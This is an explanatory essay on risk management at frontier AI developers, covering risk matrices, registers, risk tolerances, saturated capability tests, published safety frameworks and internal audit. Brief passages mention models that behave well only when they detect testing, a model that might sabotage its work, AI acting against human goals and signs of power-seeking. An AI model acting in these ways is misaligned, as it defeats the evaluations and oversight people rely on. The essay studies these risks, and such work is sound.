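Companies often plot likelihood against severity on a grid called a risk matrix, with cells coloured from green to red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to adopt them, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. He analysed their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

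For example, a company might measure probability and loss on scales from 0 to 1, where a loss of 1 is the largest it considers. It divides each scale into five equal bands, numbers them 1 to 5, and multiplies a risk's two band numbers to get its score.

| | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.39 (band 2) | 0.39 (band 2) | 4 | 0.152 |
| Hazard B | 0.05 (band 1) | 0.95 (band 5) | 5 | 0.048 |

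Hazard A has over three times the expected loss of hazard B, but B has the higher score, so the company would deal with B first. The error arises because all values within a band count the same. A is near the top of both its bands, and if its probability and loss were each 0.02 higher, its score would rise from 4 to 9.

A company may have good reason to worry more about B, since a loss of 0.95 could ruin it and a loss of 0.39 might not. But it should decide how much extra weight to give to ruin, and here the extra weight results only from where the bands happen to begin and end.

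Cox also showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more harmful hazards are also the rarer ones. Suppose a simpler grid divides each scale at 0.5, and every hazard's probability and loss add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.35 and a loss of 0.40 is low on both scales, and its expected loss is 0.14. A hazard with a probability of 0.10 and a loss of 0.65 is high on one scale, so it gets a higher rating, but its expected loss is only 0.065. The matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, so a manager who followed it would always choose the smaller risk, while one who tossed a coin would be right half the time. AI risks probably follow this pattern to some extent, since chatbots often give offensive answers that do little damage, while catastrophes would be rare.

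A severity scale also fails to distinguish between losses in its highest band. Suppose a developer's highest band covers every loss above $500 million. An attack that would cost $1 billion and one that would cost $1 trillion then get the same severity score. If they are equally likely, they also get the same overall score, although the expected loss from the second is a thousand times larger. The difference may not matter to the owners of a small developer, since either attack would bankrupt it, but anyone protecting the public would need to tell the two apart.

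Even with a higher threshold, the top severity band can still group together harms of very different sizes. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey in which experts rated AI risks on five levels of severity. The highest level covered harms such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On that scale, an epidemic that killed two million people would get the same rating as human extinction.

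A company could instead make each band cover losses ten times larger than the band below, and do the same for probability. The scores would then be logarithmic, so the company should add them, which is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. With enough bands, the trillion-dollar attack would score three points more than the billion-dollar one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for replacing ordinal scales, whose numbers show order but not distance, with numerical ranges and probability distributions. The developer would then write something like "a 0.1% to 2% chance each year of losses above $1 billion".

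Developers have little data for estimating probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision and hide how uncertain people are. This is a good objection to a single figure such as 1.3%, but a much weaker one to a wide range. Directors can see from a range of 0.1% to 2% that the experts are very unsure, which they could not learn from a score of 15.

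The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices. He accepts that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings with them, but finds that they encourage discussion and keep workshops on track. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. This is a reasonable case for using a matrix to run a meeting, but a poor one for using it to divide up a safety budget, because Cox showed that the categories cannot support that use.

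Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code still lets them express a large-scale risk as a matrix, a score or a probability distribution. Ziosi and colleagues report that its examples include a score of "moderate" or "critical". A developer could apparently state its final estimate of a catastrophic risk in one word, although the Code also requires much other work.

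### Harms that do not fit in a row

A risk register handles gradual harms badly, even when its estimates are accurate. The slow spread of unreliable AI-written text across the internet, for example, does not happen on a particular date, so it makes little sense to ask how likely it is this year. Staff might rate it as certain (5) and this year's damage as minor (1), for a score of 5 × 1 = 5. They could give the same score every year for 20 years while the total damage grew larger than that of any other risk on the register.

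Companies can respond with scenario analysis, in which staff work through how a harm might develop over many steps or years. Ziosi and colleagues describe a version that researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers break representative attacks into steps and estimate how well criminals would do without AI. They then use test results to estimate how much a model would help at each step, and combine the estimates. This method suits the developer's cyberattack entry because security experts already know the usual stages of an attack.

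It works less well for gradual harm, which has no agreed stages. Ziosi and colleagues consider discrimination and human rights violations hard to capture even with ratings in words, and note that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI. Scenario analysis can at least make a company look 20 years ahead, but it may not produce a reliable score.

Separate rows also hide how risks affect each other. In Gomez and colleagues' sketched register, three of the five risks are rated 15: the cyberattack, the theft of a model by a foreign state, and help with biological or similar weapons. A thief could remove the stolen model's filters and run it outside the company's account monitoring, so the theft would make the other two more likely. A fourth risk, rated 10, is that the company's tests fail to detect a dangerous ability. If that happened, the company would also have reason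 to doubt its ratings for the cyberattack and the weapons.

A company can deal with part of this by linking each entry to the other risks that would make it worse and the safeguards it depends on. Gomez and colleagues note that a single safeguard, such as incident response, may protect against several risks. If that safeguard failed, a linked register would show how many entries to revise. But the links cover only the company's own register. The bank cannot see the developer's register, so it may learn about the restriction on the model only when its code checks stop working. Developers would be reluctant to share entries that describe their weaknesses, since criminals and competitors could use them too.

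A risk register can only list dangers that someone has thought of. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to pay for open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack or probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. They give the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might have checked whether its model learned dangerous biology in training but overlooked that a user could supply the missing knowledge in a stack of papers. If testers found this, the developer would have to revise its assessment.

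Such testing can find surprising abilities in a model. It is much less likely to find harms that appear only after millions of people have used the model for years, because a few dozen testers cannot reproduce in a few weeks how a whole society would use it. Campos and colleagues also want developers to promise not to suppress what outside testers find, so that the findings reach the register.

Some harms have no suitable owner. If several developers cut their testing because each fears that the others will release first, no manager at any one of them can stop the race. A chief executive could own the narrower risk that the company's release dates put pressure on its competitors. That risk would be worth recording, but it would cover only one company's share of the harm, and none of the techniques above would supply an owner for the rest.

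### Adding ethical risks to ERM

Some researchers have tried to improve the system rather than replace it. McGrath, Hevner and de Vreede (2024), in *Managing Ethical Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Business Applications*, surveyed 206 people responsible for AI at American organisations that develop AI applications and have at least 100 employees. They recruited respondents through an online panel, and the sample did not match the real mix of company sizes.

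Only 75 respondents said their organisation used its ERM process for AI risks, while 150 said it used technology risk processes, and some used both. About 70% reported written ethical principles for AI, but only about 42% said their organisation monitored and enforced them. McGrath and colleagues concluded that companies did not put their principles into practice, reviewed risks too rarely, paid more attention to economic than to ethical risks, and had no solutions ready when they found an ethical problem.

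*Designing an Enhanced Enterprise Risk Management System to Mitigate Ethical Risks* (2025) proposes extending ERM with continuous monitoring, a tool for assessing ethical risks alongside the usual ones, and a database that matches known problems with remedies. In the paper's example, campaigners object to a video-conferencing company's plan to detect users' emotions. Another company with a similar feature receives an alert, reassesses its own risk, and looks up what others have done. It may then remove the feature or explain it better.

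This would improve on a spreadsheet that staff open every three months. It would also help with unforeseen harm, because one company could learn from another's mistake, but usually only after somebody has suffered or complained. A slow harm that never makes the news would not set off an alert.

The evidence that the system works is thin. McGrath and colleagues presented the design to two focus groups of experienced managers familiar with ERM. The managers supported the approach and suggested changes, but no organisation had fully implemented it. McGrath and colleagues also define ethical risk by an organisation's own norms and codes of ethics, so a company with an undemanding code would have few ethical risks to manage under this definition.

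### Records for the auditor

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, doubts that more elaborate systems would help. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), he argued that the design of ERM was partly to blame for the financial crisis.

Power's argument starts from ERM's origins in accounting, where people who rely on a control expect evidence that someone carried it out. Companies that manage every risk this way write detailed controls and document that they followed them. Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012) quotes Power's description of the auditability of these controls as "a defence against anxiety". The work is tiring, but staff feel safe because their records are in order, and they have little time left to imagine what else could go wrong. Power concluded that, in the worst case, the security ERM provides is an illusion.

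The developer's cyberattack entry shows how this could happen. The head of product wants to launch but cannot until testers succeed in fewer than 2% of their attempts. The quickest way to meet that target is to train the filters on the tricks these testers are known to use. The testers' success rate then falls, the risk score drops from 15 to 10, and an auditor finds all the evidence in place, but criminals with different tricks get through as easily as before. Lawsuits add to the problem because opponents in court may obtain the register, which gives a company's lawyers reason to prefer vague entries.

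Power returned to the subject in *Artefacts of risk management*, a 2016 essay in the magazine Risk & Regulation that discusses risk registers. He places them on the boundary between managing risks and accounting for that work to others. He writes that many studies suggest people protect their reputations by building audit trails they can defend, which may increase the overall risk. But he acknowledges that checklists save lives in cockpits and operating theatres, where the people who fill them in also make the decisions. He thinks research should determine how strongly the need for evidence distorts risk management.

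This suggests that a register is better when the head of product has to open the entry to approve a launch, much as a pilot uses a checklist, than when a compliance officer fills it in afterwards, mainly for the auditor. Power's remedy is to bring together people from different disciplines to work through what might happen, and to accept that this will be uncomfortable. Companies would still need written records, because outsiders checking their work cannot inspect a conversation.

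Outsiders rarely see a company's register, so they must judge from what it publishes. Saeri and colleagues studied 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value in December 2025, and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to search them for 24 kinds of AI risk. Human reviewers checked the result for every company and every risk. The researchers also invited companies to correct the findings, and 16 replied.

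Of the top 100 companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 also acknowledged none, with a margin of error of eight percentage points. Companies were no more likely to mention the risks that experts considered most severe than other risks. Among the top 100, 41 acknowledged discrimination and four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, but none mentioned the race between developers or the concentration of power among those who control AI. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in that group, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged that AI might act against human goals.

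The study does not make the comparison its title suggests, between the risks that companies acknowledge and those they treat. The researchers had planned to match each safeguard to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail. They could report only that 71 of the top 100 companies described at least one safeguard. Only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three companies described safeguards without acknowledging a risk.

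These results do not prove Power right, because a company may keep an excellent register without publishing any of it, and the sample leaves out developers that were not listed on a stock exchange at the time, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They do show that outsiders cannot tell a company that manages its AI risks quietly from one that does not manage them. The main international reporting scheme, the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process framework, does little to help. It asks companies how they manage AI risks, but Saeri and colleagues point out that under the latest version a company could describe its whole process without naming a single risk it faces.

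## Risk appetite, tolerance and thresholds

Before the head of product can use a risk register score of 15 to decide whether to launch a model, somebody must decide how much risk is too much. The bank set this limit broadly in its risk appetite, which allowed moderate loan losses, and more precisely in its risk tolerance, which allowed three overturned refusals in every hundred. A threshold is a measured value at which somebody has to act. The bank might set one at two overturned refusals in every hundred, so that the head of consumer lending investigates before the agent reaches three.

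Writers on AI do not use these words consistently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "risk threshold" to mean a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, which in ERM's terms is a tolerance. The paper contrasts this with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, and a compute threshold, which depends on how much computation the developer used in training. Risk is what people care about, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate. Developers' safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds as a compromise, since computation is a poor guide to danger even though it is easy to measure.

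### Whose losses are they?

A company may properly set its own risk appetite where its owners bear the losses. The owners bought their shares knowing they could lose money. They receive the profits if a gamble succeeds, they can sell if the board takes too much risk, and they can spread their savings over many companies so that one bankruptcy does not ruin them. If a start-up's directors accept an even chance of failure, that is mostly a matter for them and their investors.

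A patient whose hospital loses its computers in a cyberattack never agreed to the risk, gets no share of the profits and has nothing to sell. A developer that accepts this risk therefore needs a different justification.

Requiring the agreement of everyone at risk would be too strict. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and few people want to ban driving. Society allows it because the benefits are widespread and because lawmakers set the rules. A haulage company can decide how much risk to take on fuel prices, but it does not choose the speed limit outside a school. An AI developer can fairly argue that strangers will benefit from its models, perhaps through new medicines. That is a reason to allow some risk, but not to let the developer decide how much, since the developer would keep the profits and bear only part of the harm.

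Regulators in other industries have several ways of deciding when a risk to the public is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues mention the consent of the people affected, the use of the best available technology, and the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This principle requires a company to keep adding safeguards until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Many industries combine it with fixed limits. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

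This would change the outcome for the hypothetical company worth $100 billion that had a financial reason to refuse a $3 billion safeguard. The safeguard would save society an expected $10 billion a year, so its cost is not disproportionate and the company would have to buy it. The principle makes the company count other people's losses, though critics find it vague and say that it discourages innovation.

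### From a tolerance to a decision to stop

Campos and colleagues propose a way for developers to apply a risk tolerance in daily decisions. They worry that a developer without a stated tolerance will let risk rise gradually as its models improve.

The developer begins by setting the tolerance, preferably as the yearly probability of a given amount of harm. If the harm is hard to measure, the developer can describe it in words and still put a number on its probability. For example, the tolerance could be a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This is a lenient limit, since a developer whose risk reached it every year would have about a 65% chance of at least one such attack within ten years.

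The next step is to model the paths to harm. For example, a criminal group might get access to the model, find a flaw in some software, write malicious code, break into a company and shut down its systems. Experts estimate the probability of each step, perhaps through a Delphi survey, in which they answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Campos and colleagues suggest asking which security task a model would have to perform to give a criminal group a ten-percentage-point better chance of getting malware into a large American company. Scores on a test built from such tasks would have a clear connection to real-world risk.

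The developer then **pairs its indicators**, matching a threshold for each key risk indicator with one for a key control indicator, as in the linking field of its risk register. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, requires security level 3. This is a grade on a scale from the research organisation RAND for how well a developer protects a model from theft. The aim is to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (The paper prints "below $500M", which must be a slip.)

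Some invented numbers show how the pairing works. Experts put the yearly chance that a capable group tries such an attack with the model at 20%, and its chance of success with full use of the model at 25%. Without controls, the risk is 20% × 25% = 5% a year. To bring it down to the tolerance of 1%, the controls must defeat at least four in five attempts that would otherwise succeed. If a better model raises the group's chance of success to 50%, they must defeat at least nine in ten. Controls that still defeat only four in five would leave a risk of 2%, twice the tolerance.

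Finally, if the controls fall short, Campos and colleagues want the developer to pause development until the controls reach the required level. They also want the developer to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

The method's main strength is that the company commits itself before it sees the results. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. Its main weakness, which Campos and colleagues concede, is that nobody can yet rigorously show that meeting a control threshold keeps the risk within the tolerance. The step from a 60% test score to a 1% chance of disaster therefore rests on expert judgement, although outsiders can at least dispute a judgement that the company has written down.

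### When every model passes the test

A test becomes saturated when models solve nearly all of it. If two models both score 99% on Cybench, the score cannot show which is more dangerous, even if only one of them could plan a whole attack. The rule in the fictional example would still require security level 3, which the experts chose with a much weaker model in mind, so the developer could meet every target in its register and still exceed its tolerance.

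A harder test can replace a saturated one, but the experts would have to work out again what its scores mean, and models may soon saturate it too. Campos and colleagues also recommend indicators from outside the company, such as a rise in the criminal use of language models. These do not saturate, but they usually show a risk only after it has begun to harm people.

Developers have therefore come to rely more on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so as not to rely on those assessments alone. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*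 (2026) that, based on tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in preparation.

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard once a test is saturated. A high score no longer measures how dangerous the model is, but it removes the developer's evidence that the model is safe.

### Who should choose the number?

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set tolerances through democratically legitimate processes. Their model is aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than any manufacturer, decided that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once per billion flight hours. A fleet that flies 100 million hours a year would reach that limit with one such failure every ten years.

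AI developers have no such figure to follow, so they set a tolerance implicitly whenever they decide that their safeguards are good enough. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish an explicit tolerance, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

Those norms vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. A democratic process would make somebody answerable to the public for the limit chosen for AI, though given this variation it would not discover the correct number.

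Regulators could instead weigh risks against benefits, but few besides maritime regulators have done so systematically. Maritime regulators used aviation as a benchmark for how much benefit justifies a given risk of death, and estimated the benefit from company revenues. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

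Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set tolerances. They see a practical advantage in expressing different risks in the same units, such as expected deaths. Without a common unit, a developer that sets separate capability thresholds for biology and hacking may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk tolerances mainly to help set capability thresholds, then relying on those thresholds for most decisions. They do not want a tolerance to decide a launch by itself, because risk estimates are unreliable and staff would have an incentive to keep them low. A company could make it harder for staff to do this by dividing a biological attack scenario into stages and having different people estimate each one. Exceeding a tolerance could still have consequences. For example, the company might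 have to notify its regulator, which could veto the launch.

This is reasonable while estimates are poor, but a company that treats its tolerance as one consideration among several can always find another that outweighs it. The veto prevents this only if the person who holds it does not share the company's reasons to launch.

### Ten companies within their limits

Letting each company set its own risk tolerance does not protect the public, even if every tolerance is strict and every company keeps to it. If ten developers each accept a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and those chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6% a year. Over ten years it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

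None of the ten developers has exceeded its 1% limit, so none of their risk registers would show a breach. To keep the total risk at 1% a year, each developer would have to accept only about 0.1%. But a developer cannot work out its share without knowing how many others there are and how much risk they take. An eleventh developer at 1% would raise the yearly total to 10.5%.

The 9.6% figure assumes that the ten developers fail independently. If all ten used the same faulty safeguard and would fail together or not at all, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1% a year, though ten failures at once might do more damage. The real figure is probably between 1% and 9.6%, and no developer can calculate it from its own records.

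The American regulator of rocket launches has dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Koessler and colleagues describe how it once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. It could do this because one authority was responsible for the whole launch. No authority has set a total for AI that developers could divide among themselves.

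### Risk without probabilities

All this arithmetic requires a probability for an AI catastrophe, and Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that people often cannot supply one. She distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their rough odds, from uncertainty, where they do not know the odds and may not even know the outcomes. An insurer that covers house fires, for example, faces risk. Howell treats generative AI as a case of uncertainty because the models are complex and changeable and people use them within societies that nobody fully understands. She concludes that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. She would prefer rules for particular uses, together with ways to compensate people afterwards, including insurance.

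If she is right, a 1% tolerance may only make a guess look scientific. Koessler and colleagues accept much of the premise. They consider the main limitation of risk thresholds to be the lack of reliable estimates, which they attribute to few past incidents, rare and extreme events, and relevant information being split between companies and governments.

One reply is that experts can estimate a probability without a long record of disasters by working through an attack step by step. They have evidence about some steps, such as how often criminals get past a particular kind of defence, but the method works only for dangers that somebody has already imagined.

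Experts can also give a range instead of a single figure. With a tolerance of 1%, a developer could go ahead if the whole range lay below 1% and stop if it all lay above. A range of 0.1% to 2% would not settle the decision, so the developer would need a rule for such cases in advance.

If even a range seems dishonest, the developer can describe a scenario and ask a question it can test. Under its policy, for instance, Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The company can answer this without forecasting how many people will try. But Koessler and colleagues warn that a scenario without a probability can make a company too cautious, because other obstacles may make the harm very unlikely.

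The last reply is that when the odds are unknown and the harm would be severe and irreversible, the developer should, as a precaution, wait until it can make a strong case for safety. Applying this rule to every conceivable harm would stop nearly all new technology, and delay would also harm people if the technology would have cured their diseases. The rule is much easier to defend if it covers only a short list of catastrophes.

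Howell's own remedy has a similar difficulty, because insurers need some idea of the odds before they can set a price. Compensation also does little for people who have been killed. Her approach suits the bank's lending agent, whose mistakes a court can put right with money. For catastrophes, her objection is a good reason to distrust precise figures and expect surprises, but someone still has to decide whether to launch.

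### The limits in developers' own frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are the companies' current published frameworks for managing severe risks. None of them states a numerical risk tolerance.

| | How it expresses the limit | Who may change it | Effect of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
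| Anthropic | Capability thresholds in words | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body | May justify going ahead partly because its models add little to the risk from other developers' models |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability levels; a definition of severe harm but no maximum probability | An internal safety group recommends changes and company leaders decide, under the board's oversight | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
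| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" and an "acceptable level" of risk | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name, review updates | May accept more risk from misuse if similar public models have weaker safeguards |

The last column is the most troubling because a limit that loosens when competitors are careless gives the public the least protection when it needs it most. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies take their competitors' expected models into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The companies argue, with some force, that one developer adds little harm by offering a dangerous ability that is already freely available, and that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones.

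Anthropic has loosened its framework most clearly. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, and it now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It had already made smaller changes. In 2024, after finishing one full round of testing three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that frequent testing left too little time for better methods. In 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders.

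Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has abandoned several promises, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was always free to revise its policy, but he accepts that the company had given people the impression of a binding promise. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

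Some changes went the other way. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports, and both the board and the Trust must approve the report if comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead. The reports still don't amount to a stated tolerance. The headline claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and two readers could easily assign different probabilities to the same phrase.

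OpenAI's record is mixed. Its 2025 revision introduced the clause about rivals, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the abilities the framework tracks, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

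Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework in April 2026, adding lower capability levels to catch less severe harms and raising its recommended security against theft. But the company may still move an early-warning threshold if a model sets it off while seeming far from a critical level. That could be a sensible correction or a way to avoid an inconvenient result, and outsiders can't tell which from the framework.

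Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, shows how much a company can still decide for itself. In July 2026 the company clarified that AI tools could greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold, if overall progress did not accelerate. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" rather than by its current ones. This counts in the company's favour, because waiting for proof would have been easier.

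Under the policy, however, meeting the threshold requires a delay only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The company may also pause whenever it chooses. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy sets no numerical level of risk at which such a pause should begin or end, so outsiders will have no agreed standard for judging whether the safeguards have caught up.

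## The three lines model and internal audit

A limit on risk protects people only if somebody checks whether the company has kept to it. The head of product is a poor choice for this job, because anyone who wants to launch a model may sincerely believe its filters are good enough.

Companies usually deal with this conflict through the three lines model, in which different people manage, oversee and audit risks. The first explicit mentions of the model probably date from 2003, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it to banks. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

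### Owning, overseeing and checking

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, set out the standard version of the model in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013). By then, large companies employed compliance officers, fraud investigators, quality inspectors and many other risk specialists. The IIA worried that several of them might cover one risk while nobody covered another, and that in the worst cases they would do little more than argue about who should do what.

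Under the model, operational managers own and manage risks, running the safeguards every day and repairing them when they fail. Risk and compliance departments oversee this work by supplying methods, monitoring results and warning of new dangers. Internal auditors give the board and senior management independent assurance about how well the other two groups are doing their jobs.

The IIA acknowledged that a risk department "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board, because it belongs to management and may help design the safeguards. Internal auditors can, because they report to the board and do not run the activities they check.

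The IIA (2020) later revised the model and dropped the word "defense" from its name. *Corporate Governance*, a summary by the accountancy body CPA Québec, notes that the new version covers creating value as well as protecting it, and gives the board a larger role. In the IIA's description, the board sets the company's risk appetite, delegates risk management to executives, and hires and fires the head of internal audit.

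The IIA also explained that the lines are roles, which people perform at the same time and which need not match departments. One person may run a product and advise others on its risks. This flexibility makes the model usable in a small start-up, but it also makes it easy for a company to claim to follow it. Internal auditors have less freedom. They cannot make management's decisions or give assurance about work they were recently responsible for, so if the head of internal audit also runs the ERM programme, the board needs somebody else to audit it.

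### The model at an AI developer

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI sets out who would do what at an AI developer. Research leads and product managers would own the risks of the models they build, and a single executive above them, such as the chief technology officer, would answer for those risks. Schuett advises against dividing this responsibility between executives, because each could then leave it to the others.

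A risk team and the company's lawyers support and challenge the people who build the models, and a chief risk officer is in charge of the process. Lawyers belong in this group if they only give advice, but those responsible for making the company comply with the law belong with the managers who own the risks.

Schuett thinks developers should generally avoid putting their safety researchers in the risk team, because safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Another reason for caution is that a researcher who invented a filter has a stake in its success and is badly placed to challenge other people's claims about it.

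Schuett found in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors, the third group in the model, but that these auditors often neglected the risks AI poses to society. Those companies need to teach their auditors about AI. Smaller research companies usually had no internal auditors, so they would have to set up a team or give the job to at least one person.

In the developer's register, the head of product owns the risk that criminals will use the model for cyberattacks. The chief risk officer should ask whether the target for the filters is strict enough. Internal auditors should check whether the chief risk officer asked and whether the answer was sound.

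### One engineer's concern

Suppose an engineer at this developer learns that her colleagues trained the filters on the tricks the company's testers normally use. The testers now get past the filters in 1% of attempts, which meets the target of under 2%. The engineer tries some unfamiliar tricks and gets through in 15% of attempts. She thinks the company should delay the launch.

| Who hears the concern | What they should do | How the concern can stop there |
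|---|---|---|
| Head of product | Delay the launch and order new tests | Points to the official 1%, or threatens the engineer's job |
| Risk team | Repeat her test and challenge the head of product | Sees only the results the product team sends, or lacks the skill to judge them |
| Chief risk officer and chief executive | Tell the board that the target no longer measures the danger | Report that the filters "meet the target" and that more tests will follow |
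| Internal audit | Investigate how the team got to 1% and report to the board | Has no audit of the filters planned before the launch, or gives way to the chief executive |
| Board | Question the executives and, if necessary, stop the launch | Hears too late, or hears in time and accepts the risk |

The executives' report is probably the hardest of these failures to notice, because everything in it is true and outside directors have little chance of spotting what it omits. Such a report is less likely if the chief risk officer can speak to the board without the chief executive's permission, which the IIA's model allows.

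A separate route through internal audit can bring more concerns to the board. Suppose, for illustration, that the head of product, the risk team and the senior executives each pass on 70% of well-founded concerns. Only about 34% then reach the board (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the engineer can also go to internal audit, and that route works half the time, about 67% get through. This assumes that the two routes fail independently. If one chief executive can intimidate both the chief risk officer and the auditors, the second route adds much less.

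A later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), recommends such a route. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her. Internal auditors do not answer to the research lead, so she has more reason to trust them. They also work for the company, so she can show them secret information that might be dangerous to publish. Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors do not usually play this role.

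### The case for internal auditors, and its limits

Much of Schuett's case concerns problems that nobody has reported. A company may fail to cover a risk because no one is responsible for a diffuse harm, because two teams each think the other is handling it, or because the person in charge lacks the time or expertise. Assigning roles under the three lines model should expose some of these gaps, and internal auditors can look for the rest. Companies can also use the model to find duplicated work, but Schuett would tolerate a good deal of duplication to avoid gaps in the coverage of catastrophic risks.

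Schuett finds it plausible that gaps in coverage contributed to some of the cases classed as severe in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. He concedes that no public data show this, so a sceptic could still argue that such gaps are rare or affect only minor risks.

He has a better argument about practices that look good on paper but do not work. A developer's tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead because staff may not test for the right ability, or because a model may behave differently in the world than in the laboratory. A model might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. The people who run the tests are often the people who built the model and want to release it.

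Internal auditors could question the choice of tests and try to predict later results from earlier ones to see how far the results generalise. They could sit in on meetings where staff interpret the results, and they could hire outside hackers to attack the company's security. They could also check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Schuett suggests using interviews and document reviews to find out whether staff treat the framework as a mere formality.

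Finally, internal auditors can tell the board how much to trust the information it receives. For example, the chief risk officer might report how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit might add that the method for estimating them is flawed. Schuett mentions the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of its members then had to resign after a revolt. Those directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett does not claim that an internal auditor would have changed the outcome, which would be hard to establish.

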